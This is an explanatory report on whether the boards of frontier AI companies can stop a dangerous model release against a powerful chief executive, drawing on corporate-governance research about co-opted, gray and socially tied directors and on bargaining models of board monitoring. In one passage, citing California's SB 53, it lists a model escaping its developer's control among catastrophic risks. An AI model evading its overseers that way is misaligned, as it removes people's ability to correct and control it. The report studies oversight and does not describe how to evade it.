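# Board independence from chief executives and the oversight of catastrophic AI risk

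## What a board can do, who chooses it, and what stopping an AI system requires

A board of directors is the small group of people who hold legal authority over a company and appoint its chief executive. Some companies that build the most capable AI systems have also given their boards, or a committee or trust connected with the board, the task of halting the development or release of a system that looks too dangerous. Whether directors can do this against the wishes of a powerful chief executive is largely a question of corporate governance, the rules and habits by which people run and oversee companies. Economists and lawyers were studying this question long before AI companies existed.

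Suppose a company has trained a new model. Its testers find that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but they disagree about how much that help matters. The chief executive has listened to them and wants to release the model because a competitor is about to release a similar one. The board's seven or so directors must decide. The chief executive is one of them, probably knows more about the model than the others do, and may have brought several of them onto the board.

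Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has seven directors, and a separate body of trustees can appoint and remove four of them. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that the company's share prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the chief executive or a deputy decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can still halt the release.

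### What directors do

Much of the relevant law is Delaware's because both companies are incorporated there. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business under the direction of its board unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. By default, a majority of directors must attend for a vote, and a majority of those attending decides. On a board of seven, four votes decide a matter if everyone attends, and three are enough if only four directors attend.

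Directors advise and monitor the chief executive. As advisers, they act as a sounding board and offer expertise on subjects such as strategy and finance. As monitors, they check what the chief executive does, correct it, and find a replacement if necessary. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008), a survey of the economic research, divides the assessment of managers into watching their actions and judging their ability.

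A board's two jobs, advising and monitoring the chief executive, interfere with each other. A chief executive who tells the directors more will get better advice but also closer supervision. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) therefore argues that a chief executive may withhold information from a board that monitors closely.

The board also hires the chief executive and can dismiss him or her, which is how it ultimately enforces its other instructions. Directors can order a chief executive to cancel a release, but if the chief executive stalls or complies only on paper, their remaining option is to appoint someone else. A board that cannot credibly threaten dismissal will therefore have trouble stopping anything the chief executive is determined to do.

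Delaware law lets a board delegate nearly all its authority to a committee of even one director, with exceptions such as changing the bylaws. A three-person safety committee could therefore lawfully hold the power to stop a release. But a board that creates such a committee by ordinary resolution can usually abolish it the same way, so it matters whether the committee's power rests on a resolution, the charter, or an agreement with someone outside the company.

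### How a director gets a seat

Shareholders elect directors, but in most elections the list has only as many candidates as there are seats. *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2025) describes how boards usually delegate the work of finding and proposing those candidates to a nominating committee made up of directors. At listed companies, exchange rules generally reserve this task for independent directors.

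The committee gets names from sitting directors, who suggest people they know, from chief executives, and from search firms, which produce lists for a fee. Some shareholders have a contractual right to name a director. Since 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, has required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent nominee. If a search firm recommends someone the chief executive asked it to evaluate, the company must name both the chief executive and the firm as sources.

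Chief executives still have a say in choosing directors when a committee controls the process. Ferri and colleagues give the example of Hewlett-Packard, whose nominating committee in 2011 let the newly appointed chief executive, Leo Apotheker, join an ad hoc group looking for directors. The group selected four people with professional ties to him, and investors criticised the board heavily. Usually the influence is harder to see. At the very least, the chief executive approves the slate, the list of nominees that the board puts to shareholders, as Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) point out in *Co-opted Boards*.

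The slate then almost always wins. The median director at companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market by value, won 98% of votes in 2026, according to Governance Intelligence's *Governance chairs remain under pressure* (2026). Even directors who lose the vote usually keep their seats. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends*, by Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues (2026), counted 63 American nominees that year who failed to win a majority. Only four had left their boards, and the companies had refused the resignations of 11.

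Voting rules make it hard for shareholders to vote a director out. Many companies elect directors by plurality, meaning the candidate with the most votes wins, so an unopposed nominee needs only one vote. Other companies require a majority, but a director of a Delaware company who falls short stays in office until a successor takes over or the director leaves. The losing director is usually expected to offer to resign, but the rest of the board may refuse the offer. Shareholders get a real choice mainly when a dissident investor nominates rival candidates, which is rare.

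Board seats also change hands slowly. The search firm Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) counted 364 new independent directors at 500 large American companies, about 7% of all their directors. At that pace, roughly half the seats on a typical board turn over in seven years. A chief executive who stays that long will have a board where about half the directors joined during his or her tenure, even without trying to replace anyone.

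Under Delaware law, a company's charter may let the holders of one class of stock elect their own directors and may give those directors more votes than other directors. Founders can use such provisions to keep control, but a company can also use them to prevent management from choosing some directors.

### Independent, gray and co-opted directors

A formally independent director has no job, business or family tie to the company that the rules count as disqualifying. The ties listed in Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's guide, include employment by the company within the past three years and receiving more than $120,000 from it in a year on top of directors' fees. The board must also decide that no other relationship compromises the director, so directors judge their own colleagues. Neither friendship with the chief executive nor a recommendation from the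 chief executive automatically disqualifies a director.

A gray director is an outside director who has business, family or other ties to the company or its managers. Typical cases in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shades of Gray in Board Independence* (2016) are former employees, and bankers or consultants who earn money from the company. Companies sometimes have discretion over whether to report a former employee as gray or independent.

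A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. This label depends only on dates. Coles and colleagues reason that such directors are more likely to feel allegiance to the chief executive, who had a part in their appointment, whatever their formal status. They define two measures:

- Co-option is the number of co-opted directors divided by the size of the board.
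- Non-co-opted independence is the number of independent directors who were there before the chief executive, divided by the size of the board.

A board of seven might consist of the chief executive, one retired executive and five formally independent directors, three of whom joined after the chief executive took over. The other four members were already on the board. By the usual measure, the board is 71% independent (five of seven). Its co-option is 43% (three of seven), and its non-co-opted independence is only 29% (two of seven).

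The measures work less well at a company whose founder has been chief executive from the start. Every director appointed later counts as co-opted, even one whom an outside body chose to resist the founder. Assessing the board of a young AI company therefore requires asking who chose each director, as well as when.

### Why a stop decision is unlike ordinary monitoring

Catastrophic AI risk here means the risk that an AI system contributes to deaths or damage on a very large scale. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, defines it in law. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, or $1 billion in damage, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law covers crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without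 meaningful human intervention, a model's escape from the control of its developer or user, and expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many people who worry about AI have far larger disasters in mind, up to human extinction, but even the legal threshold is well beyond what most boards discuss.

A stop decision is a decision to halt or delay the training, internal use or release of an AI system because of its risks. Most of the harm it prevents would fall on people outside the company, while the company bears the cost of stopping. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. This is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people the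 company affects and a stated public purpose. The form gives directors legal grounds to accept a loss in order to protect people outside the company, but does not require them to strike any particular balance.

In ordinary monitoring, directors can also look at audited accounts, the share price and what competitors earned in the same year. If the chief executive is doing badly, these figures will sooner or later show it, and a board that acts a year late has lost money. The harm that a stop decision is meant to prevent may never have happened before, which would leave directors no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood. They have to judge the risk before it appears in any result. Even afterwards, if they halt a release and nothing terrible happens, the company has visibly lost revenue and nobody can show that the decision was right.

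Some decisions to stop an AI system must also be made too quickly for a board. After a two-week pause in training, OpenAI adopted automated monitoring that is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff who cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false must pause the run at once. Seven directors with other jobs will not meet in that time, but they can approve the rule beforehand, find out whether staff followed it, and decide whether the work may resume. Release decisions normally allow more time, so they are a more natural point for a board to step in.

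### Four conditions

A board can stop an AI system only if it has the legal power to do so, enough information to decide, the willingness to act, and the ability to make its decision hold.

Directors have legal power over a decision when the charter, the bylaws or a binding agreement lets them make it. Delaware boards have broad general authority, and courts there defer to the business judgment of directors who act loyally and carefully. The problem is more often in the detailed rules, such as when a board has the authority to stop a release but no rule requires anyone to ask it first.

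Directors need to learn of a danger in time and be able to understand it. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees, so a board can meet its legal duty while knowing only what management passed on. On financial matters, boards also have outside sources. Adams and colleagues doubt that boards can detect misconduct by managers directly, and see them as dependent on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the press. Directors have fewer such sources about what an AI model can do.

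Willingness is the readiness to vote against the chief executive even when doing so is uncomfortable and the evidence is incomplete. How a director is selected should matter most here, but the risk of speaking up matters too. In one economic model that Adams and colleagues describe, a director who voices a bad opinion of the chief executive risks losing the seat if the other directors turn out to disagree, so seven directors may each have doubts and still approve the release.

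A board with the legal power to make a decision may still be unable to make it hold. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days. Staff can refuse to work for the new management, investors can threaten to withdraw, and shareholders can often replace the directors. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason. Directors elected by a separate class of stock have more protection, because only that class can remove them without cause. NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) uses the term "controlled company" for one in which a single person, group or company has more than half the votes for directors. If the chief executive holds those votes, the board's decision may last only until he or she calls a vote.

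Nobody has a sample of boards that stopped dangerous AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from other companies and other decisions. Economic models can explain why a successful chief executive would gain influence over the people who monitor him or her, but not how often this happens. Studies of appointments show whom boards pick when the chief executive takes part. Comparisons of boards filled before and after a chief executive's arrival show whether monitoring weakens. Monitoring is often measured by turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much more likely a chief executive is to lose the job when the company does badly. These comparisons have trouble separating cause from effect, because companies choose their boards for reasons that also affect performance. Natural experiments, in which an outside event such as a new rule changes some boards and leaves others alone, are better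 evidence of cause, but only for the change the event made. Minutes, recorded votes, interviews and laboratory experiments show how people speak up or keep quiet in a group. Failed banks and companies whose products killed people are the closest comparisons to catastrophic risk, but they are few, and everyone now judges them with hindsight. The evidence from AI companies consists of legal documents, which establish what directors may do, and very few occasions on which directors tried to use those powers.

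## Theory: why successful chief executives gain influence over their boards

Directors can dismiss the chief executive, so it is not obvious why they would let him or her influence who joins the board. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) offers a widely cited economic explanation. In its model, a chief executive who has done well is hard to replace and can therefore bargain for, among other things, a board that will monitor him or her less closely. The directors give up some independence because they want the company to earn more and think the chief executive is good at the job, not because anyone is corrupt or careless.

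### How the bargain works

The theory assumes that at the start neither the directors nor the chief executive knows how able the chief executive is. Hermalin (2003), in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, defends this assumption by arguing that success depends heavily on the match between a person and the job, and that both sides are likely to be equally uncertain about that match. The directors then raise their estimate of the chief executive's ability if the company's first results are good and lower it if they are bad.

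If the estimate falls below what they would expect from a replacement, the directors can dismiss the chief executive immediately. Otherwise the two sides bargain over future pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board. A replacement would have no bargaining power, because plenty of other candidates would take the job. An incumbent with an excellent record has considerable bargaining power, because the company would probably do worse under a replacement.

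After the bargain, the board may inspect, which means making an effort to learn more about the chief executive's ability than the results have already shown. Directors might question senior staff, hire consultants or just read their papers carefully. If they find something bad enough, they dismiss the chief executive. An inspection can only raise the risk of dismissal for a chief executive the board already intends to keep, and the job is worth more to him or her than the salary. Chief executives therefore prefer directors who are unlikely to inspect.

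Adams and colleagues explain why a board tends to give up some independence before it offers the chief executive more money. The board has already chosen the amount of inspection it thinks best, and a small move away from that amount reduces its net gain very little, whereas every extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar. Suppose an inspection is worth 0.2 to the board, in units of profit, and inspecting with probability p costs it 0.2p². The best choice is p = 0.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.05. If a friendlier new director brings p down to 0.4, the gain falls only to 0.048, while the chief executive's chance of facing an inspection drops by a fifth.

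The model has a single round of bargaining, but the same reasoning would apply at the next vacancy. The friendlier board would regard 0.4 as the right amount of inspecting, and another small reduction would seem just as harmless. Over several vacancies, a board could greatly reduce its inspecting without its members ever making a concession that seemed large to them.

Hermalin represents a board's friendliness to the chief executive with a single number, the weight that directors put on the company's earnings relative to the trouble of monitoring. The weight is lower when more of the directors are executives, when they are short of time, when they have close personal ties to the chief executive, or when they avoid conflict in the hope of seats on other boards. Friendliness therefore includes more than personal loyalty, and a formally independent director with three other jobs may monitor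 no more than an old friend of the chief executive would.

### A worked example

Let m be how much more profit the board expects from the present chief executive than from a replacement. An inspection would lead the directors to revise that figure up or down, and s is the typical size of the revision (its standard deviation). If revisions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then:

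value of inspecting = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula, which simplifies one in Hermalin's paper, compares what the board can expect with and without an inspection. Without an inspection, the board keeps the chief executive and expects m. With one, it keeps the chief executive only if the revised figure is above zero, and otherwise hires the replacement, who is worth zero by definition. An inspection therefore has value only because it might change the board's decision. The average value with an inspection is s·φ(m/s) + m·Φ(m/s), and subtracting m gives the formula.

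With s = 1, the results are:

| Expected advantage over a replacement (m) | Value of inspecting | Chance that an inspection ends in dismissal | Does a board with inspection cost 0.1 inspect? | Does a board with inspection cost 0.25 inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better) | 0.40 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 (good) | 0.20 | 31% | Yes | No |
| 1 (a star) | 0.08 | 16% | No | No |

A board with an inspection cost of 0.1 does not inspect the star. This is the right choice for expected profit, because about five inspections in six would only confirm that the star should stay. But about one apparent star in six is worse than a replacement, and the board will not find out. The cost of 0.25 could describe directors who do the same work but dislike confrontation. They inspect only a chief executive who looks no better than the alternative.

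Success therefore protects a chief executive even if the board's membership stays the same, because it raises m and so lowers the value of inspecting. New, friendlier directors then make the board less willing to inspect for the same benefit. Time in office has a similar effect to success. Hermalin shows that a board monitors less when it has a more precise estimate of the chief executive's ability, because further evidence is less likely to overturn that estimate. In the example, if years in office have cut s from 1 to 0.5, the value of inspecting the good chief executive (m = 0.5) falls from 0.20 to 0.04, and neither board inspects.

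Directors who hate dismissing chief executives also have less reason to inspect them. *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) fitted a model of boards learning about chief executives to the actual rate of forced departures. The model matched the data only if the average board behaved as if replacing a chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this apparent cost to entrenchment, meaning protection from dismissal at shareholders' expense, rather than to real losses from a change of leader. If the directors in the example treat a dismissal as costing 1, a chief executive who is no better than a replacement is as safe from dismissal as a star. Inspecting that chief executive is worth 0.08, so a board for which inspection costs 0.1 will not do it.

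### What the model predicts

*Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) lists predictions of the model. A board should become less independent over a chief executive's tenure. Companies should be more likely to add independent directors after poor performance, when the chief executive has little bargaining power. Dismissals should also depend more on performance at companies with more independent boards (higher turnover-performance sensitivity).

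The table illustrates that last prediction. The board with a cost of 0.1 dismisses 31% of good chief executives and no stars, so the difference between good and excellent results matters a great deal to its chief executive. The board with a cost of 0.25 dismisses nobody in either group. Even very friendly directors will act when the published results are terrible, because they also want profits and can see without an inspection that a replacement would do better. They are likely to miss trouble that has not yet affected the accounts, as would be the case with the danger from an AI model before its release.

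In their 2003 survey, Hermalin and Weisbach judged the evidence for all of these predictions strong. Later findings were more mixed. Adams and colleagues report that Boone and co-authors found boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares, and more independent where outside directors owned more shares. But Baker and Gompers found no reliable relationship between a chief executive's tenure and the proportion of directors from outside management. That proportion is a crude measure of independence, since a board can keep the same number of outsiders while it fills with the chief executive's appointees.

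If the model is right, it is also risky to draw conclusions from a simple comparison of companies. Suppose companies with friendly boards perform as well as the rest. That could mean that independence is useless, or equally that good chief executives bargained their way to friendly boards, in which case their earlier success explains both the results and the board. Hermalin and Weisbach call the second reading "equilibrium" because, under it, each company has reached the arrangement that suits its circumstances. A rule that forces a company to change may then do harm.

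A rule that made boards tougher would still leave the chief executive with bargaining power. In Hermalin's model, the chief executive would work harder to look more able, and would demand higher pay to make up for the extra effort and the less secure job. Shareholders might or might not benefit from this exchange. For people outside the company who are at risk from its products, the higher pay would be a low price for a strict board, but they are not party to the bargain.

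### Why a friendlier board might know more

In the bargaining model, a board that is willing to make the effort can always learn more. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* instead assumes that much of what directors know comes from the chief executive. A more independent board will use that knowledge to interfere more, and beyond some point the chief executive would rather go without the board's advice than speak openly. The board then loses much of its ability to monitor. Shareholders who understand this may choose a friendlier board.

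The earlier example can show how a tougher board might end up learning less. Take the good chief executive, with m = 0.5. If he or she is open with the board, s is 1, and an inspection ends in dismissal 31% of the time. If he or she is guarded, inspections reveal less. Say that s falls to 0.4, which brings the chance of dismissal down to 11%. Openness thus adds about 20 percentage points to the risk that each inspection carries. Suppose the job is worth 10 to the chief executive and the board's advice is worth 1.5:

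- A board that inspects nine times in ten makes openness cost 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8. This is more than the advice is worth, so the chief executive says little.
- A board that inspects half the time makes openness cost only 1.0, so the chief executive talks.

Inspecting the guarded chief executive is worth only 0.02 to the board, compared with 0.20 for the open one. Before the cost of inspecting, the tougher board therefore gains about 0.02 on average and the friendlier board about 0.10. The friendlier board can also give better advice.

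By this argument, the best board is only partly friendly, because a board that never inspected would hear everything and dismiss nobody. It should be friendlier when the chief executive controls more of the information. If directors can also learn from staff, auditors or outside testers, silence protects the chief executive less, and the board can be tougher. Outside directors tend to perform worse where information about a company is hard to get, which fits the theory.

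The paper also compares companies with one board to those with two, as in much of continental Europe, where a separate body supervises management. If different people advise and monitor, a chief executive can seek advice without informing the people who might dismiss him or her, so the monitors need their own sources of information.

Adams and colleagues describe another argument for weaker boards, from a model by Almazan and Suarez. A chief executive may have to put in years of personal effort before a strategy pays off. A strong board could wait until the effort has been made and then threaten to hire someone else unless the chief executive accepts less pay. A chief executive who expects this might not make the effort. A board too weak to carry out the threat avoids the problem, but it will also be weak when it ought to dismiss a chief executive.

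### Adding harm to people outside the company

In both the bargaining model and the friendly-boards model, the board's aim is the company's profit. Hermalin's directors weigh only earnings against the trouble of monitoring. Harm to outsiders affects such a board only if the company has to pay for it, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, or if the directors care about it for its own sake. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so a board that thinks only of profit will ignore most of the harm in a very large disaster. Even at a public benefit corporation, the directors decide how much weight to give such harm.

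The same arithmetic can describe a board's decision whether to stop the release of an AI model. Here m is the extra profit the company expects from releasing the model instead of holding it back, and the inspection is thorough testing before release. If m and s are both 1 and one unit is $100 million, a board that looks only at profit values the testing at 0.08 units, or about $8 million. If the testing costs $10 million, counting delay and friction with the chief executive, the board skips it.

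Now suppose there is a 1% chance that releasing the model would do $5 billion of damage to outsiders, that the company would not have to pay for it, and that thorough testing would reveal the danger. The expected harm is $50 million. Directors who count all of it would still value release at $50 million on balance, so without testing they would go ahead. But testing is now worth about $57 million to them, seven times as much as before, because it would catch the one model in a hundred that they would badly regret releasing. The directors' concern for outsiders therefore does little good unless it leads them to have the model tested.

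Directors who dislike confrontation can still choose to test if they care enough about harm to outsiders. If they give that harm only a tenth of its full weight, testing is worth about $12 million to them, so a board for which testing costs $10 million will narrowly choose to do it. A board for which testing costs $25 million will do it only if it gives the harm more than about 36% of its full weight.

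A larger possible harm also changes the chief executive's incentives. If the model has a 1% chance of causing $15 billion in damage, the expected harm of $150 million exceeds the expected profit, and directors who count that harm in full will refuse to release the model untested. Testing is then worth about $107 million, because it would probably clear the model for release. A chief executive who wants the revenue therefore has a strong reason to help with the tests, but only if he or she believes the board would refuse to release the model without them.

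Concealment also matters more once harm to outsiders counts. If a guarded chief executive leaves testers with only a 50% chance of spotting the danger in the $5 billion case, the value of testing to directors who count the harm in full drops from about $57 million to about $38 million. This supports the case for a friendly board, but only up to a point, because the chance that a board stops a dangerous model is the chance that it learns of the danger multiplied by the chance that it then acts. A tough board that learns of the danger half the time and always acts will stop 50% of dangerous releases, while a friendly board that learns of it 90% of the time but overrules the chief executive in only 40% of those cases will stop 36%.

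The bargaining model gives a further reason to worry about AI companies in particular. In the model, the board takes good results as evidence of the chief executive's ability. That is sensible if ability means earning profits, but profits reveal little about how well someone judges rare dangers. More capable AI models probably bring in more revenue and can also do more damage, so a chief executive would win a friendlier board at about the time when close oversight became most valuable to everyone else.

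Pressure from the board can also lead a chief executive to launch bad projects. Adams and colleagues summarise a model by Dominguez-Martinez and co-authors in which the chief executive knows how good a project is and the board does not. If the board dismisses anyone who launches nothing, a chief executive with only bad projects will launch one to keep the job. The board may accept this because the outcome reveals how able the chief executive is. The information may be worth the loss when the loss falls on the company, but when the project is a dangerous AI model, much of the loss falls on other people.

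In the same model, a board that promises to keep the chief executive for a set period removes the pressure, and he or she then launches only projects that look profitable. An AI company's board could make a narrower promise not to dismiss a chief executive for delaying a release on safety grounds. The board would have to accept that a poor chief executive might use safety as an excuse for having nothing ready to sell.

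## Studies of director selection: what happens when the chief executive takes part

If chief executives bargain for friendlier boards, the directors who join those boards should differ from those who join others. Researchers cannot observe the bargaining, so they compare companies where the chief executive clearly helped choose directors with companies where that did not happen. They also look for ties and sympathies that the independence rules do not cover.

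### When the chief executive sits on the nominating committee

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, counted a chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the nominating committee, or if the company had no such committee. The second criterion relies on the assumption that the chief executive runs the search when there is no committee. The data are American and date from 1994 to 1996, before exchange rules generally required independent directors to run the search.

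Companies whose chief executive was involved in selecting directors appointed fewer independent outside directors and more gray directors with conflicts of interest. When these companies appointed an independent director, their share prices responded significantly less well than other companies' did. In a 1998 draft, Shivdasani and Yermack added that these independent appointees were more likely to sit on many other boards. In Hermalin's terms, directors with so little time also count as friendly.

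It is harder to say what would have happened if the same companies had kept the chief executive out. At a company still run by its founder, the board may include bankers and lawyers who have worked with the founder from the beginning, and taking the founder off the committee might not change who joins next. A successful chief executive might also have bargained for both the committee seat and friendly directors, and would keep that bargaining power after losing the seat. Shivdasani and Yermack noticed that companies had recently begun to remove their chief executives from the selection of directors. The companies that had not may have had the strongest chief executives, in which case the comparison exaggerates the effect of the committee seat.

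### Recommendations from outside the committee

Chief executives can still suggest names to a committee they do not sit on. Ferri and colleagues searched company filings to find who had recommended 20,746 new independent directors who joined American boards between 2010 and 2019. Despite the disclosure rule, companies named the source for only 5,590 of them. Search firms recommended 42% of these directors, sitting independent directors 29%, and chief executives or other executives about 20%. The true figure for executives is probably higher, because companies that disclosed some sources and not others were more likely to omit the source when a new director had a direct connection to the chief executive.

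Ferri and colleagues found little sign that independent committees accept the chief executive's candidates because the chief executive knows better people than the directors do. Directors recommended by executives had no more executive experience than those recommended by independent directors, and they had less board experience and smaller networks. Their appointments did not bring a better share-price reaction. The evidence fitted better with executives recommending people loyal to the chief executive. Executives' recommendations were more common where the chief executive also chaired the board. Among directors with a direct connection to someone on the board, 84% of those recommended by executives were directly connected to the chief executive, against 49% of those recommended by independent directors. Once on the board, the executives' candidates also met more opposition in shareholder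 votes.

Search firms do less to weaken directors' connections to the chief executive than their reputation suggests. About 26% of the directors they recommended had a direct connection to the board, and in 70% of those cases it was to the chief executive. Roughly 18% of all directors recommended by search firms were therefore connected to the chief executive, compared with about 21% of those recommended by independent directors.

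Ferri and colleagues had data only on the candidates who won seats, so they could not tell whom the committees had turned down. They also had too few disclosures to test whether boards with more of the chief executive's candidates made worse decisions.

*Strategic Director Appointments* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) points out that a chief executive who appoints relatives or business associates invites scrutiny, and that nominating independent outsiders with a particular expertise is a subtler way to shape the board. At an AI company, a chief executive could fill every vacancy with respected experts in finance and sales, leaving a board that is independent by any test but unable to understand a safety evaluation.

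### Directors who resemble the chief executive or already agree

People tend to prefer candidates like themselves. *Who Shall Govern?* (Westphal and Zajac, 1995) examined whether new directors resembled the chief executive or the existing directors in age, professional background, level of education, and insider or outsider status. New directors tended to resemble the chief executive when the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and the existing directors when the board was more powerful. Chief executives who were more similar to their boards also tended to receive more generous pay.

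Boards also choose directors like themselves, so taking the choice away from the chief executive does not by itself bring in people who think differently. Nor does a director who resembles the chief executive necessarily defer to them. A later study by the same two researchers came closer to measuring behaviour. According to the summary in Fracassi and Tate (2012), *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, companies whose chief executives had more control over selection were more likely to add directors who had gone along with policies friendly to the chief executive at other companies.

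For most directors, nobody can check what they thought of the company before they joined its board. Sell-side analysts, who work for brokers, are an exception because they publish advice on whether to buy a company's shares. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studied analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered. Of the recommendations these analysts had made, 82.0% were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 56.9% among other analysts. The rules nevertheless treated the analysts who became directors as independent.

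The appointed analysts also had worse records than other analysts, so it is hard to argue that the boards were simply hiring the best judges of their business. Some of the gap could come from the candidates, since an analyst who admires a company may be more willing to join its board. Analysts are also an unusual source of directors, so the percentages may not apply to directors from other backgrounds. But the same could easily happen with views about safety. Someone who has publicly called a company's AI models safe, or called worries about them overblown, could join its board as a formally independent director.

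### Ties that the independence rules ignore

The rules on independence cover jobs, money and family. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, added social ties. They studied the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, from 1996 to 2005, and checked whether each director shared a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry with the chief executive. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority, compared with 62% when directors also had to be socially independent.

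Cardinal Health's board, for example, had 13 members in 2000, ten of them formally independent. One of the ten came from the chief executive's home town, had graduated from the same university, and had given the chief executive's son a job. Four others of the ten also had informal ties to the chief executive, so only five of the 13 directors were independent both formally and informally.

A shared background is weak evidence of friendship, because two people from the same region may never have met. Fracassi and Tate therefore looked for evidence that a director and the chief executive had met. They counted a tie if the two served together at another company, had both worked for the same company in the past, had attended the same school at the same time, or were active in the same club or charity. Their data covered 2,083 large and medium-sized American companies and about 20,000 directors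 between 2000 and 2007. On average, 15% of a company's directors had such a tie. At the bank Citi in 2001, when Sandy Weill was chief executive, 56% did.

Fracassi and Tate then tested whether powerful chief executives get more directors they know. They measured power mainly by an index of six provisions that protect managers from shareholders. A one-standard-deviation rise in this index went with an 18% increase in new directors' ties to the chief executive. The effect is modest, and their statistical model accounts for only 2% to 4% of the variation in ties among some 4,500 new directors. When they measured power by the chief executive's time in office instead, the result was too weak to rule out chance.

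New directors often know someone on the board, though not necessarily the chief executive. *Director Appointments* (Cai, Nguyen and Walkling, 2022) examined 9,801 appointments between 2003 and 2014 and found that 69% of new directors had professional ties to the board they joined, compared with 13% of potential candidates. A tie could be direct (the two people had worked at the same company) or indirect (they had a colleague in common). Taken at face value, these figures mean that a person with a tie was about 15 times as likely to be appointed as a person without one.

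Most people in a database of directors were never serious candidates for a particular seat, so in a working-paper version of their study, covering 9,923 appointments, Cai and colleagues compared each new director with people who had joined the boards of similar-sized companies in the same metropolitan area within a year. In this comparison, a tie to the board raised the odds of appointment by 64%. A tie to the chief executive multiplied the odds by 2.3 and a tie to another director by only 1.3, even though independent directors were already supposed to be running the nominating committees in this period.

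Only 7% of the new directors had educational ties to the board and 2% had social ones, and most of these ties overlapped with professional ones. This does not fit well with Hwang and Kim's emphasis on universities and home regions. Cai and colleagues note that directors probably report their jobs more fully than their clubs. A shared university may also do little to help someone join a board but still affect how they behave once on it.

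### Whether directors with ties monitor less

Hwang and Kim found that a formally independent board majority made no significant difference to a chief executive's pay. Where the majority was also socially independent, pay was on average $3.3 million lower, about a quarter of the $12.8 million average. At those companies, dismissal also depended more on performance.

The extra pay at companies with socially tied boards was associated with worse operating performance afterwards. That would be surprising if these were simply complicated companies that needed both a talented, expensive chief executive and a friendly board to advise him or her.

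Fracassi and Tate had a better way of separating cause from effect. They studied directors who died in office or reached the company's retirement age, because these departures have less to do with the company's fortunes than resignations do. The departing independent director had a tie to the chief executive in 151 cases and no tie in 816. Company value, measured as the market value of the assets relative to their value in the accounts, rose about 7% more when the departing director had a tie.

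The estimate is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level and only 17 of the 151 departures were deaths. Retirements are weaker evidence than deaths, since some directors stay past the official retirement age, perhaps because the company is in trouble and wants their help. The gain was concentrated at companies whose shareholders had weak rights, but the difference between those companies and the rest could be due to chance. If the difference is real, ties to the chief executive matter most where shareholders cannot make up for a passive board, which would include companies whose founders control the vote.

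A chief executive usually proposes a large acquisition and the board has to approve it, much as it would have to approve the release of a risky AI model if the company gave it that power. Companies with more ties between directors and the chief executive made more acquisitions, and their bids cost their own shareholders $473 million on average, $354 million more than the bids of other companies. The losses were again concentrated in companies whose shareholders had weak rights. Boards with more ties to the chief executive thus seem to have approved more bad proposals, even though the losses fell on their own shareholders. Directors have less reason to resist a proposal when the harm would fall on people outside the company.

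### What a share price can measure

Several of these studies judge an appointment by its effect on the share price. Researchers take the company's return over a few days around the announcement and subtract the market's return to get the abnormal return. If the shares rise 0.5% over three days while the market rises 0.8%, the abnormal return is minus 0.3%. The method assumes that investors quickly work out what the new director will mean for future profits.

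The share price reaction to a single director's appointment is almost uninformative, because share prices move for many other reasons. In the working paper by Cai and colleagues, the average abnormal return was 0.25%, with a standard deviation of 4.9%. In a sample of 300 appointments, the margin of error would be larger than that average, so only studies of thousands of appointments can reliably detect a difference of this size.

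Cai and colleagues also had to account for the possibility that investors were reacting to the kind of company that appoints the chief executive's acquaintances, rather than to the new director. They used two kinds of outside event that change whom a chief executive knows without directly changing the company. Deaths of acquaintances at other companies shrink the network, and mergers involving connected companies enlarge it. Using only the variation from these events, they estimated that appointing someone with a tie to the chief executive lowered the share price by about 1.3%. Such directors also received a share of the shareholder vote 3.9 percentage points lower, compared with 2.1 points lower for those with a tie to other directors. Because the events changed the networks of whole boards by less than 2% on average, the estimates apply only to the few appointments that such small changes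 could have affected.

Other evidence on share prices is less clear. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* reported weaker share-price reactions to new directors when the chief executive took part in choosing them, but *The importance of network recommendations in the director labor market* found no evidence that investors respond less well to directors who got their seats through connections. The results may differ partly because connected directors include people recommended by other directors as well as by chief executives.

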